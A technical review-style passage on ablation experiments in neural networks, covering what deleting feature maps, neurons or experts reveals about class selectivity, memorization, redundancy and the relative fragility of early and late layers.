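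The damage to the preferred category is informative because the neurons were chosen for *improving* the total loss when deleted. Given that damage, the other 999 categories had to improve on balance for the total loss to fall, so their gain is uninformative. Repeating the comparison for all selective neurons would show whether they usually harm other categories.

The choice of images also limits the result. Kanda and colleagues used only the five images in each category that the network recognized best. AlexNet classified 99.4% of these correctly, compared with 56.5% of the full validation set, and gave the correct class an average probability of 94% instead of 46%. The test is therefore likely to miss neurons that are useful mainly for difficult images.

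They then deleted many neurons at once and varied the mix of selective and non-selective ones that remained, this time measuring top-5 accuracy. Mixed sets performed best, and sets made up entirely of either kind did worse, so the selective neurons did contribute to accuracy. This held for both networks and for different definitions of "selective". A researcher who used the single deletions as a guide and removed all the selective neurons first would have ended up with a worse network.

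### Why a harmless deletion is weak evidence

A large drop in accuracy on a class shows that the trained network depends on the deleted map for that class. A small drop is harder to interpret because other maps may have compensated for the loss. *Selectivity considered harmful* warns that a researcher could then wrongly dismiss a property that the network needs but several units share.

Redundancy matters for the dispute over selectivity because a selective map could be harmless to delete if the network has several like it. Its low damage score would then be a poor measure of the group's value. Meyes and colleagues found evidence of such overlap in their MNIST network, where deleting two units together did more damage than the two single deletions combined. Amjad and colleagues argued that single deletions often have too little effect to reveal which properties make a neuron important, and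 deleted growing groups of neurons instead.

Deleting a map from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed that map during training. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), deleting class-selective neurons did more damage in early epochs than in later ones. A neuron that looks dispensable in the trained network may therefore have been important earlier.

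The gap between what a unit responds to and what it does also appears when researchers restore activity instead of deleting it. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) reports such an experiment on an image-reconstruction network, using images corrupted by speckle, a grainy kind of noise. The researchers restored the activity of 36 neurons that responded selectively to the speckle, but the reconstructions did not improve.

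## Deleting growing numbers of feature maps at random

Deleting one map may do no harm because other maps compensate for its loss. A researcher who doesn't know which maps those are can keep deleting maps at random until accuracy falls. Morcos and colleagues used this method and found that networks that had memorized their training images lost accuracy after fewer deletions than networks that had learned real patterns.

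### From random orders to a curve

The experimenter puts the maps in a random order and deletes them a few at a time, measuring accuracy after each deletion, until none are left. The experimenter repeats this with new random orders and averages the accuracy curves.

The first k maps in a random order are a random subset of size k, so the averaged curve estimates the expected accuracy after deleting k randomly chosen maps. It is only an estimate because ten orders include just ten of the roughly 5 × 10^152 ways to choose 256 maps from 512. The subsets in each order are also nested, so deleting an important map early lowers the rest of that order's curve.

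Averaging over deletion orders can hide how accuracy falls in each one. Suppose a network has 90% accuracy as long as one particular map is present, and 10% without it. In every order, accuracy drops abruptly when that map is deleted. Because this is equally likely to happen at any point in the order, the average curve is a straight line from 90% to 10%. A network that lost the same small amount of accuracy with every deletion would produce the same line. The two networks differ in the spread between orders. After half the maps are deleted, the first network has 90% accuracy in half the orders and 10% in the others, a standard deviation of 40 points, while the second has 50% in all of them.

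Results can vary widely between random sets of the same size. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) reports the effects of separately deleting 500 random sets of 140 maps from one layer of an image-denoising network. On average, deleting a set weakened the network's response to a visual illusion by 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. The middle 95% of effects ranged from strengthening the response by 21.4% to weakening it by 28.2%. An average over ten such sets would have a standard error of about 4 points, nearly as large as the average effect. A classifier's accuracy may vary much less, but a curve of mean accuracy is hard to interpret without the spread.

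### Memorizing networks fail sooner

Morcos and colleagues deleted units from three kinds of network. They deleted neurons from both hidden layers of the MNIST network, each of which had 512 neurons. In the 11-layer CIFAR-10 network and the 50-layer ImageNet network, they deleted feature maps only from the last three layers. Those layers hold 1,536 of the CIFAR-10 network's 2,816 maps. Each curve was an average over ten random deletion orders.

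For each dataset, they trained some networks on the true labels and others on labels partly or completely shuffled among the images. Shuffling keeps the number of images with each label the same but breaks the link between an image's content and its label, so a network can fit a shuffled label only by memorizing the image.

They measured accuracy on the training images, using the same labels as in training. Test accuracy would have been useless for the fully shuffled networks, which could do no better than chance on new images even with every feature map intact. All the networks had learned their training labels almost perfectly, so every curve started near 100%.

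On all three datasets, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner, although more shuffling did not always mean an earlier fall. Morcos and colleagues got a similar result on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to every unit instead of deleting some. The memorizing networks are therefore fragile to noise as well as to the loss of whole units.

### Robustness to deletion and test accuracy

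Shuffled labels are an artificial case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels. The networks had the same layers and training images, and differed only in their initial weights, the order of the images, and the learning rate (the size of each training step). The researchers varied the learning rate so that some networks would generalize better than others.

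The five networks that generalized best kept their accuracy through more deletions than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200 networks, those with a larger area under the deletion curve tended to have lower generalization error (a smaller gap between performance on training and new images). The networks formed separate clusters instead of a smooth trend, perhaps because of how training finds solutions. Differences in learning rate alone could have produced such clusters, but the correlation was also present within them.

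The strongest result came from 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained with 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size, two per combination. The area under the curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Morcos and colleagues then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. The following table compares their success with blind guessing.

| The chosen combination was | Largest area | Random guess |
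|---|---|---|
| The best of the 48 | 13% | 2% |
| Among the best 5 | 83% | 10% |
| Among the best 10 | 98% | 21% |

The combination chosen using the area was seldom the best, but on average it was only about one percentage point less accurate than the best. Morcos and colleagues suggested that researchers could use the area to choose training settings when they have too few labelled images to set some aside for testing, and perhaps also to decide when to stop training. In an MNIST network, the area began to shrink just as the test loss and training loss diverged, and in a CIFAR-10 network its rank correlation with test loss during training was −0.728.

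The area under a curve depends on the network's starting accuracy as well as on how long the curve stays high. A bad learning rate can leave a network inaccurate even on its training images, which lowers the whole curve. Unless the areas are measured relative to each network's starting accuracy, this could account for part of the 0.914.

The link was weaker in a later test. Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, trained 96 CIFAR-10 networks with different batch sizes, optimizers and penalties on large weights, then deleted random maps from the last three convolutional layers. The correlation between area and generalization error was −0.61, which accounts for about 37% of the variation. The correlation was stronger, at −0.82, when they instead reduced the information in those layers by approximating each layer's activity as a sum of a few shared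 patterns and varying the number of patterns.

The area can also change when performance does not. *AL2* (2020) proposes an extra training loss on a network's activations and uses the area to check whether the loss improves generalization. In networks trained with dropout, which silences random units during training, the extra loss increased the area even between epochs 300 and 400, when performance was about the same with or without it.

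The deletion curve has a good record on CIFAR-10, but that record is too narrow for the curve to replace a test set. The three sets of networks cover one dataset and a small range of architectures, and a measure that works in one setting may fail in others. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, describe an earlier study that tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. They note that many widely used measures correlate only weakly with generalization.

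### Why memorization might make a network fragile

Morcos and colleagues explained their results in terms of description length, the length of the shortest complete description of what a network has learned. A network that has found a pattern can apply it to thousands of images, while a network that memorizes needs something like a separate entry for each one. The memorizing network has a longer description, so it should use more of its capacity and therefore more of its maps. A random deletion is then more likely to remove a map that the network uses.

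This argument covers how often deletions remove a map in use, but not how much each removal harms the network. Suppose one network uses 300 of its 1,500 maps and another uses 1,200. Deleting a random 10% removes about 30 used maps from the first and about 120 from the second, which is a tenth of the used maps in both cases. The second network is more fragile only if losing a tenth of its used maps harms it more. That could well be true of a memorizing network, for example if each memorized image depends on a few maps with no backups. But the lack of backups would then explain the fragility, rather than the number of maps in use.

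In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small fully connected networks on modular addition (adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 31). With ordinary training, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were nearly unused. When they made the training signal equally strong for every neuron, the network learned the same method of addition but spread it over almost all 256. These networks were more robust to random deletion, but their average test accuracy was slightly lower (97.6% instead of 99.8%). This goes against the pattern that Morcos and colleagues found, though modular addition is very different from recognizing photographs.

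Collins and colleagues also found that networks trained on true labels lose their advantage when the deletions are not random. Removing the main patterns of activity in a layer damaged these networks more than the memorizing ones. Networks that generalize well may thus depend heavily on a few shared patterns, which random deletion only partly removes because each is spread over many maps.

### Random deletion in newer networks

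Recent studies mostly use random deletion as a baseline for methods that choose which maps to delete. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) tested ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network with 1,024 maps in its last stage. Shu deleted these maps in 50 random orders and recorded the probability the network gave "Birman", a cat breed, on photos of Birmans. The average probability was about 0.90 with 40% of the maps deleted and 0.83 with 70%. These figures cover a single class and measure confidence, not accuracy.

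Shu also measured accuracy for four networks, but trained a new output layer on the remaining maps each time. The results in the following table therefore measure how well the class can be predicted from the remaining maps, not how much accuracy the original classifier would lose. Each result with maps removed is an average over random selections.

| Network | CIFAR-100: all maps | 90% removed | 98% removed | Stanford Dogs: all maps | 90% removed | 98% removed |
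|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 88.2% | 87.5% | 80.7% | 91.8% | 91.2% | 85.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 78.6% | 75.1% | 89.3% | 84.5% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.6% | 80.0% | 59.6% | 79.0% | 57.6% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 78.1% | 75.1% | 49.5% | 78.6% | 65.3% | 22.5% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 varied classes, all four networks came within three points of their full accuracy with only a random tenth of their maps. On Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds, DenseNet-121 lost 21 points with the same fraction left. The number of maps a network can spare therefore depends on the task, possibly because telling similar breeds apart requires maps that add little when the classes are as different as bicycles and whales.

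The same percentage can also mean different numbers of maps in different networks. Removing 98% leaves 41 maps in ResNet-50's last layer but only 11 in ResNet-18's, which probably explains much of the gap between the two networks in the 98% columns.

### Why a curve can stay flat

A curve plotted against the number of maps deleted can be flat because many maps are idle. If 900 of 1,000 maps are idle, deleting 50 at random removes only about five that the network uses. Idle maps make little difference to a curve plotted against the share of maps deleted, because deleting half of all maps removes about half of the used ones. If that curve stays flat up to 50%, the network can usually do without half of the maps it uses.

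It may be able to do so because its maps back each other up, and they need not be copies to do this. In the last layer of a network with a simple output stage, each map adds something to the correct class's lead over a rival class or takes something away. Let L be the total lead, n the number of maps, and s the standard deviation of their contributions to the lead. After deleting a random share q of the maps, and ignoring any constant in the class scores,

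average remaining lead = (1 − q)·L

standard deviation of the remaining lead ≈ s·√(n·q·(1 − q))

The rival overtakes the correct class only if the remaining lead is negative. How often this happens depends on q and on the ratio R = L / (s·√n), which measures how large the lead is compared with the variation between maps. The table below gives the approximate probability, assuming the remaining lead is normally distributed.

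| Share of maps deleted | Strong lead (R = 3) | Weak lead (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 0.01% | 6% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 16% |
| 70% | 2.5% | 26% |
| 90% | 16% | 37% |

When the lead is strong, accuracy hardly changes until well over half of the maps are deleted, even though every map contributes and they all differ. This is true even when many maps favour the rival class. In a layer of 512 maps with R = 3, about 45% would do so if the contributions also followed a bell curve. The calculation also suggests that weaker leads could be another reason why memorizing networks might fail sooner, whether or not they use more maps.

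Real maps also overlap in what they respond to. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, 2026) deleted single maps from three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, without retraining. They then replaced each missing map with a reconstruction computed from eight others in its layer. Among deletions that had raised the loss by more than 0.001, the reconstruction helped in 84.3% of cases and undid a median of 68.7% of the damage. This shows that other maps often held much of the missing information, but the network did not fully use it on its own, since these deletions had raised the loss.

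A curve can also look flat because the damage is limited to a few classes. If Bau and colleagues' scene classifier could no longer recognize ten typical classes out of 365, its overall accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points.

This explanation works only if few classes are affected. If each class depended on its own single map, a network with half its maps deleted at random would lose the ability to recognize about half the classes, and overall accuracy would roughly halve. If accuracy stays flat up to that point, the network can't be like this, but each class could still depend on a group of ten maps, any three of which are enough. Deleting half the maps at random would leave fewer than three of a class's ten maps only about 5% of the time.

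## Comparing early layers with late layers

Morcos and colleagues deleted maps only from the last three layers of their convolutional networks, so their deletion curves don't cover the early layers. Other researchers have damaged each layer separately and found that late layers usually tolerated more damage than early ones, though in some networks a late layer was the most fragile.

### Connections and whole maps in AlexNet

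Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, damaged one layer at a time in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, without retraining it. They first set randomly chosen connections (single weights in a filter) to zero, which distorts feature maps but does not delete them. The intact network had a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The following table shows the accuracy that remained after they removed half of a layer's connections.

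| Damaged layer | Top-5 accuracy | Share of the original accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 26.9% | 66.0% |
| conv2 | 60.7% | 23.2% |
| conv3, conv4 or conv5 | at least 70.8% | at most 10.5% |

The network lost less than 30% of its performance when over 70% of the connections were removed from one of the top layers. Removing the same share from conv1 reduced performance almost to chance. The fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 were even more robust: the network lost under 5% of its performance when 80% of their connections were removed. However, these layers had been trained with dropout, which prepared them for missing inputs.

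These figures are for removing connections, not whole feature maps. Cheney and colleagues also deleted whole maps, which did more damage than removing the same share of connections in almost every comparison. In conv2 to conv5, accuracy fell almost linearly as more maps were deleted. A linear fall from 79.1% to chance would leave accuracy at about 40% with half the maps deleted, whereas removing half the connections from conv3, conv4 or conv5 lowered it by at most 8.3 points. AlexNet's late layers were therefore not very tolerant of losing maps, and look tolerant only in comparison with conv1, where deleting 30% of the maps reduced the network's performance by over 70% and deleting half reduced it by over 95%.

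Cheney and colleagues suggest that a filter keeps much of its information after losing some connections. Each conv3 filter adds up 2,304 weighted inputs, and a random half of them may still produce a faint, noisy version of the same map. A conv1 filter has only 363 weights. If it detects edges, its positive and negative weights must cancel out on plain areas of the image, and removing weights at random can upset that balance.

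### Two fragile late layers in VGG-19

Meyes and colleagues expected the early layers of VGG-19 to matter most, since all classes depend on simple patterns such as edges. They took a version with batch normalization, trained on ImageNet, and deleted 10% and then 25% of the filters in each of its 16 convolutional layers. Accuracy fell most when they deleted filters from the layers they number 33 and 46. Their numbering appears to count every operation, including normalization and pooling, which would make these the 11th and 15th convolutional layers. Deleting filters from layer 40, probably the 13th, barely affected accuracy, even at 25%. In some earlier layers (7, 17 and 20), deleting 25% reduced accuracy much more than deleting 10%, so layers 33 and 46 stood out less at 25%.

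Meyes and colleagues took each filter in turn and deleted it together with the filters whose weights were most similar. If similar filters can substitute for each other, this method removes a map and its substitutes at once, and a random deletion of the same size might do less harm. The choice of filters also mattered a great deal. When they deleted 25% of layer 46 in five copies of the network, top-5 accuracy varied by up to 30 points.

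The ranking of layers also differed between classes. One ImageNet class lost much more accuracy than the other classes shown after 10% of layer 7 or layer 20 was deleted, but less after 10% of layer 33 was deleted. The network recognized other classes slightly better after deletions, especially in layer 49, the last convolutional layer, where the overall effect was small.

Retraining repaired most of the damage, even in the two fragile layers. Meyes and colleagues alternated between deleting a random 25% of a layer's filters and retraining the network, until about 80% of the filters were gone. The network recovered to within 4 percentage points of its original top-5 accuracy. Although the intact network relied heavily on those layers, it could be retrained to work with far fewer of their maps.

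### Ranking units across layers or within them

Differences between layers can distort attempts to find out which units matter. Amjad and colleagues showed this in fully connected networks, where the units are single neurons. Their networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) had two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and those for CIFAR-10 had four, with 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. They averaged results over 50 networks with different random starting weights for each of the smaller designs and 35 for the larger.

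Researchers ranked the neurons by entropy, mutual information or Kullback-Leibler selectivity, then deleted increasing numbers of them, starting from the bottom or the top of the ranking. If a measure identifies the important neurons, deleting the lowest-ranked ones should do less damage than deleting at random, and deleting the highest-ranked ones should do more.

Ranking all of an MNIST network's neurons together reversed the result for mutual information. Deleting the least informative neurons reduced accuracy somewhat more than random deletion in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, and much more in networks trained with dropout. This happened because mutual information, like selectivity, usually rises with depth, so the least informative neurons were mostly in the first layer. In the dropout networks, almost all the early deletions came from that layer, and accuracy collapsed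 as the number of deleted neurons approached 100, the size of the layer.

Ranking the neurons within each layer gave the opposite result. In networks with ReLUs, deleting neurons with low mutual information or selectivity generally did less damage than random deletion, and deleting those with high values did more.

In Simpson's paradox, a relationship holds within every group but reverses when the groups are combined. The table below shows how this can happen in a made-up network with two layers of three neurons each.

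| Neuron | Layer | Information about the class (bits) | Accuracy lost if deleted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 10 |
| D | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |

Within each layer, deleting a more informative neuron does more damage, so the rank correlation between informativeness and damage is 1. Across all six neurons the correlation is −0.54, because every second-layer neuron is more informative than every first-layer neuron but does less damage when deleted. Deleting the three least informative neurons in the combined ranking would remove the whole first layer, so no information about the image would reach the second.

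The paradox may account for part of the negative correlation in Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, but not for the one Kanda and colleagues found within a single layer of AlexNet. Amjad and colleagues also found exceptions. In the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks, deleting the neurons with the lowest Kullback-Leibler selectivity did more harm than deleting neurons at random. The relationship was weak in networks that used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLUs, and unclear in networks trained with batch normalization. Batch normalization is common in convolutional networks, so the within-layer result may not carry over to them.

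### Idle neurons and spare neurons

In the third hidden layer of Amjad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Deleting those 70 left the network unable to classify, while deleting the other roughly 180 had almost no effect because they were idle.

In the 500-neuron fourth layer, classification failed only after about 250 of the top-ranked neurons were deleted. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. If the network had depended on just those 100, deleting them would have made it fail, so the other 150 must have been able to do at least part of the same work. The result does not show that those 150 could have matched the full network's accuracy on their own.

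Comparing the two numbers distinguishes idle units from spare ones. If the smallest group of units that is sufficient is also the group whose deletion makes the network fail, as in the third layer, the remaining units are idle. If a much larger group must be deleted before the network fails, some of its units can substitute for others. Amjad and colleagues also saw signs of spare neurons in the smaller networks. Deleting the 50 lowest-ranked neurons in the second layer of the FashionMNIST network had a negligible effect on accuracy, although the layer's neurons were generally active and informative.

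### Why late layers might tolerate more deletion

Late layers usually have more maps than early ones. In VGG-19, deleting 10% of a layer removes about 6 maps from the first layer and about 51 from the last. Having more maps can make a layer more tolerant of random deletion even if no map is idle or a copy of another. In the previous section's model of random deletion, a correct prediction survives more often when the ratio of its lead to the variation between maps is large. If each map contributes the same amount on average, this ratio grows with the square root of the number of maps. If the ratio is 1 in a last layer with 64 maps, deleting half of them causes an error in about 16% of cases, compared with 0.2% in an otherwise similar layer with 512.

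Width cannot fully explain the difference between early and late layers. AlexNet's conv2 and conv5 both have 256 maps, but removing half the connections reduced performance by 23.2% in conv2 and by at most 10.5% in conv5.

An error in an early layer also passes through more of the network, and each layer can enlarge it. If each layer multiplied an error by 1.5, the error would grow about 58-fold over ten layers but only 2.25-fold over two. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) derives this kind of exponential growth mathematically, and reports that adding noise to the lower layers of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy more than adding it to the upper layers. *Residual networks classify inputs based on their neural transient dynamics* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for networks that add each layer's output to its input. In *Internal noise in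 deep neural networks* (2026), noise in the first hidden layer of small networks also did more harm than noise in the last. Every hidden layer had 20 neurons, so width cannot explain the difference.

This evidence concerns noise and small disturbances, while deleting a map is a large disturbance. Cheney and colleagues also objected that if amplification were the only cause, robustness should keep improving with every layer, but AlexNet's conv3, conv4 and conv5 were about equally robust. Their results for VGG-16 fit the amplification explanation even less well. They added random noise to one layer's weights at a time, with the same standard deviation as the weights. The network lost only 3.56% of its performance when they added noise to the second convolutional layer, although 14 layers come after it. It lost up to 5.03% when they added noise to a layer from the sixth convolutional layer onwards.

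Late layers may also tolerate deletion because many of their maps are barely active for any given image. *Lazy Evaluation of Convolutional Filters* (2016) reports setting the least active maps in a VGG network to zero, choosing them separately for each image. Zeroing 80% of the 512 maps in the last convolutional layer reduced accuracy by only 0.4%. Early layers were generally much more sensitive, though the most sensitive was the fourth convolutional layer (conv2_2), not the first. Most late maps therefore contributed little to classifying any one image, but a map that can be deleted for a photo of a ski slope may be needed for a photo of a bedroom.

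Li and colleagues found something similar when they deleted the filters with the smallest weights from VGG-16. The network kept its accuracy when they deleted filters from layers where many were weak compared with the strongest one. In layers where deletion reduced accuracy, the filters were closer to each other in strength. VGG-16 was designed for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but they trained it on CIFAR-10's ten, so it may have had an unusual amount of spare capacity.

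Idle maps do little to protect a layer when researchers delete maps at random, so they explain tolerance much better when researchers delete the weakest maps. Idle maps could therefore largely explain the results of Li and colleagues and the *Lazy Evaluation* experiment, but AlexNet's tolerance of random damage needs another explanation.

More recently, Ameen and Vadera (2026), in *Loss-Aware Feature-Map Pruning in Convolutional Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits*, also removed the maps whose absence seemed to do the least harm. They identified them by repeatedly masking single maps and measuring the change in loss on small batches of images. The table below shows the share of maps they removed from each layer of two networks without reducing accuracy.

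| Convolutional layer | Four-layer network, CIFAR-100 | AlexNet, 102 kinds of flower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 13% | 11% |
| 4 | 16% | 12% |
| 5 | – | 11% |

The share of feature maps deleted rose with depth in the CIFAR-100 network but not beyond the second layer in AlexNet. Ameen and Vadera had first trained AlexNet on ImageNet and then adapted it to flowers, and they suggest that some of its early filters were unnecessary for the new task. Accuracy had not fallen when they stopped deleting, so these shares are not upper limits on how much could be removed.

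### Redundant early maps

Late maps appear to be harder than early ones to reconstruct from the other maps in their layer. This is evidence against the explanation that late layers tolerate deletion because their maps back each other up. Safaai and colleagues searched for the smallest group of maps that could predict a given map nearly as well as a larger set of candidates from the same layer. In the layers nearest the image, one other map was enough for 28–48% of maps, and Safaai and colleagues call these pairs near-duplicates. In the deepest layers, 67–78% of maps needed ten or more others.

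Part of this difference could come from width, since a layer with more maps has more partial matches to combine. The measure is also relative, so one map may predict another nearly as well as a larger group does even if neither prediction is good. Still, deleting maps that needed larger groups to predict them did no less damage than deleting other maps, and perhaps slightly more.

*Efficient Inference of CNNs via Channel Pruning* (2019) describes a method that removes some of the maps entering a layer and approximates the missing ones. With this correction, VGG-16's early layers were more robust than its later layers at the same percentage of removed maps. In ResNet-50, a layer in the last block was much more sensitive to removal than one in the first. These results are consistent with early layers containing near-duplicate maps.

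These results conflict with those of Cheney and colleagues only if "redundant" and "prunable" mean the same thing. An early map may be redundant because it has a near-duplicate. But deleting it doesn't automatically make the next layer give the duplicate more weight, and the missing contribution disturbs every later layer. Early maps could therefore be easy to replace but harmful to delete without a replacement, while late maps could be safe to delete even if they are hard to reconstruct exactly, because the prediction depends on many partly independent contributions. This would explain why the test used affects whether early or late layers appear more redundant, but it is not a general rule, since Casper and colleagues studied both properties and found no consistent trend with depth.

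### A language model with a fragile last layer

Late layers do not tolerate deletion in every deep network. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts language model. Each of its 16 layers contains 64 small networks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router in each layer selects eight experts, and the layer computes a weighted sum of their outputs.

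Engmann and colleagues removed one to seven of the eight active experts from one layer at a time, starting with the most heavily weighted. They tested six layers, numbered from 0, and measured the average increase in the model's loss at 500 positions in a text.

| Layer | 1 expert removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
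| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

Removing two experts from the last layer did more damage than removing seven from any other layer tested. A loss increase of 0.431 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell to about 65% of its former value, while an increase of 0.083 means it fell to 92%. The test included no layers between 9 and 15, so the fragile region could begin before the last layer.

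Most of the damage fell on a minority of tokens. Deleting seven experts from the last layer raised the loss by a median of less than 0.02, but for the worst-affected 5% of tokens the loss rose by at least 2.633, which reduces the probability of the correct token to 7% of its former value or less. The average increase therefore overstates the damage to a typical token. Similarly, overall accuracy can understate how much deleting a map harms one class.

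Removing an expert also changed the layer's output about 41 times as much in the last layer as in layer 0. The size of the change cannot fully explain why the damage was concentrated at the end, because another mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE, had a similar 38-fold increase without the same concentration. Later layers may also correct some errors instead of amplifying them, and no layer follows the last one to correct its errors.

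An expert is much larger than a feature map, and its output affects every channel of the layer at once. The experiment therefore can't show that the last layers of convolutional networks are fragile, but it is evidence that depth alone doesn't explain why late layers tolerate deletion.

The pattern also varies among transformers, the family of networks that includes most language models. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) removed runs of whole layers from three transformers that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs. In all three, removing a long run of early layers or a shorter run of late ones reduced accuracy little, but removing the layers in between reduced it much more. Studies of language models have more often found the removable layers in the middle and towards the end.

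## Deleting the feature maps that matter most to a class

Zhou and colleagues compared random deletion with class-targeted deletion in conv5 of the AlexNet trained on Places. For each of the 365 scene classes, they deleted maps one at a time, each time choosing the remaining map whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Five of these deletions reduced accuracy on the target class by about 28 percentage points on average, and ten reduced it by more than 40. Deleting random sets of maps made a negligible difference.

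The intact network classified 50.6% of images correctly, so after ten targeted deletions it correctly classified fewer than 11% of the images in an average target class. Those maps were only 3.9% of the 256 in the layer. Random sets of this size did little harm, as expected from the results of Cheney and colleagues. They found that AlexNet's accuracy fell almost linearly as they deleted more random maps from a layer such as conv5, and at that rate deleting 3.9% of the maps would lower accuracy by about 3 points.

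### Twenty maps for ski resorts

Bau and colleagues ran a similar experiment on conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the layer's 512 maps by how much damage deleting each one alone did, then deleted the top maps together. For "ski resort", the top four maps responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Maps deleted | Balanced accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance is 0.27%) |
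|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy understates the damage because its chance level is 50%. Suppose the network labels an image "ski resort" whenever that class scores highest. For an average class, the network then wrongly applies the label to only about 0.1% of images from other classes, so a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means that the intact network recognizes about 63% of ski resorts. By the same calculation, it recognizes about 28% after losing the top four maps and 7% after losing the top 20.

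The result for ski resorts is typical. When Bau and colleagues deleted the 20 most important maps for each class in turn, balanced accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average, which corresponds to recognizing about 6% of its images. Twenty of 512 maps is again 3.9% of the layer, and both experiments left the network with similarly little ability to recognize the class.

The ski-resort deletion also lowered accuracy on other classes. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which amounts to about 256 points summed over all 365 classes, and ski resorts account for only about 56 of them. The other classes therefore lost about half a point each on average, though the loss probably fell mostly on scenes that also contain snow or mountains.

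Most of the 20 maps must matter to other classes too. The 365 top-20 lists have 7,300 places for only 512 maps, so an average map is on about 14 lists. The lists show which maps each class depends on, but they do not divide the layer into a separate group for each class.

### Why random deletion seldom finds them

A random deletion is unlikely to remove many of the maps that any one class depends on. If a researcher deletes 20 of the 512 maps at random, the expected number of a class's 20 key maps among them is

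20 × 20 / 512 ≈ 0.78

The probability of missing all 20 key maps is

(492/512) × (491/511) × … × (473/493) ≈ 0.44

The deletion removes exactly one key map about 38% of the time and two or more about 18% of the time. It removes four or more 0.55% of the time, which would affect about two of the 365 classes. The chance of removing all the top four maps for ski resorts is about 1 in 580,000.

A deletion curve for overall accuracy can therefore start out flat even if every class depends heavily on a few maps. Most classes lose at most one key map, and the few that lose more hardly affect the average. The following table shows what happens to a class's 20 key maps as more maps are deleted at random.

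| Maps deleted at random | Average number of key maps lost | Chance that all 20 survive | Chance of losing at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (4%) | 0.8 | 44% | under 0.01% |
| 51 (10%) | 2.0 | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 128 (25%) | 5.0 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 256 (50%) | 10.0 | under 0.01% | 59% |

A curve that stays flat until half the maps are gone is stronger evidence of backup, because by then a class has lost, on average, half of its key maps. It is still little evidence about the effect of losing all 20 key maps together, since a random half of the layer includes all 20 only about once in 1.5 million draws. Targeted deletion can be used to find the most damaging combinations of maps, whereas random deletion measures the damage from typical ones.

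The same arithmetic helps explain why targeted deletion barely changes overall accuracy. If the top-20 lists of two unrelated classes overlap only by chance, deleting the 20 maps for ski resorts removes an average of 0.78 maps from the other class's top 20. For most classes, the ski-resort deletion is therefore much like a random one.

Even random deletion can affect some classes more than others. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) describes deleting 10% to 50% of the units in one layer of a small convolutional network and averaging each class's accuracy change over 100 random selections. One class lost much more accuracy than the others, and another lost very little. The paper suggests that the network may use more of its capacity for the first class, or may represent the second more redundantly. Random deletion alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because a class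 with few key maps and a class with many interchangeable ones would both tend to keep their accuracy.

### Keeping only the key maps

Bau and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the 20 most important maps and deleting the other 492. Balanced accuracy on ski resorts fell by just 3.7 points, to 77.7%. The average drop across all 365 classes, each with its own top 20 maps, was 3.6 points.

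The network can still recognize most ski resorts with only the 20 key maps, but almost none with only the other 492, so those 492 maps can't replace the key maps for this class. Amjad and colleagues' fully connected networks showed the same pattern in their third hidden layer, where the neurons outside the active group were idle. Here, though, the 492 maps are idle only for ski resorts. They are necessary for the other classes, since overall accuracy is only 2.1% without them.

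To recognize a given class, the network can do without most of the layer's feature maps, but the other maps can't make up for losing all the key ones at once. This conclusion applies only to the network as trained, because the remaining maps might still contain enough information for a new classifier to learn to recognize ski resorts.

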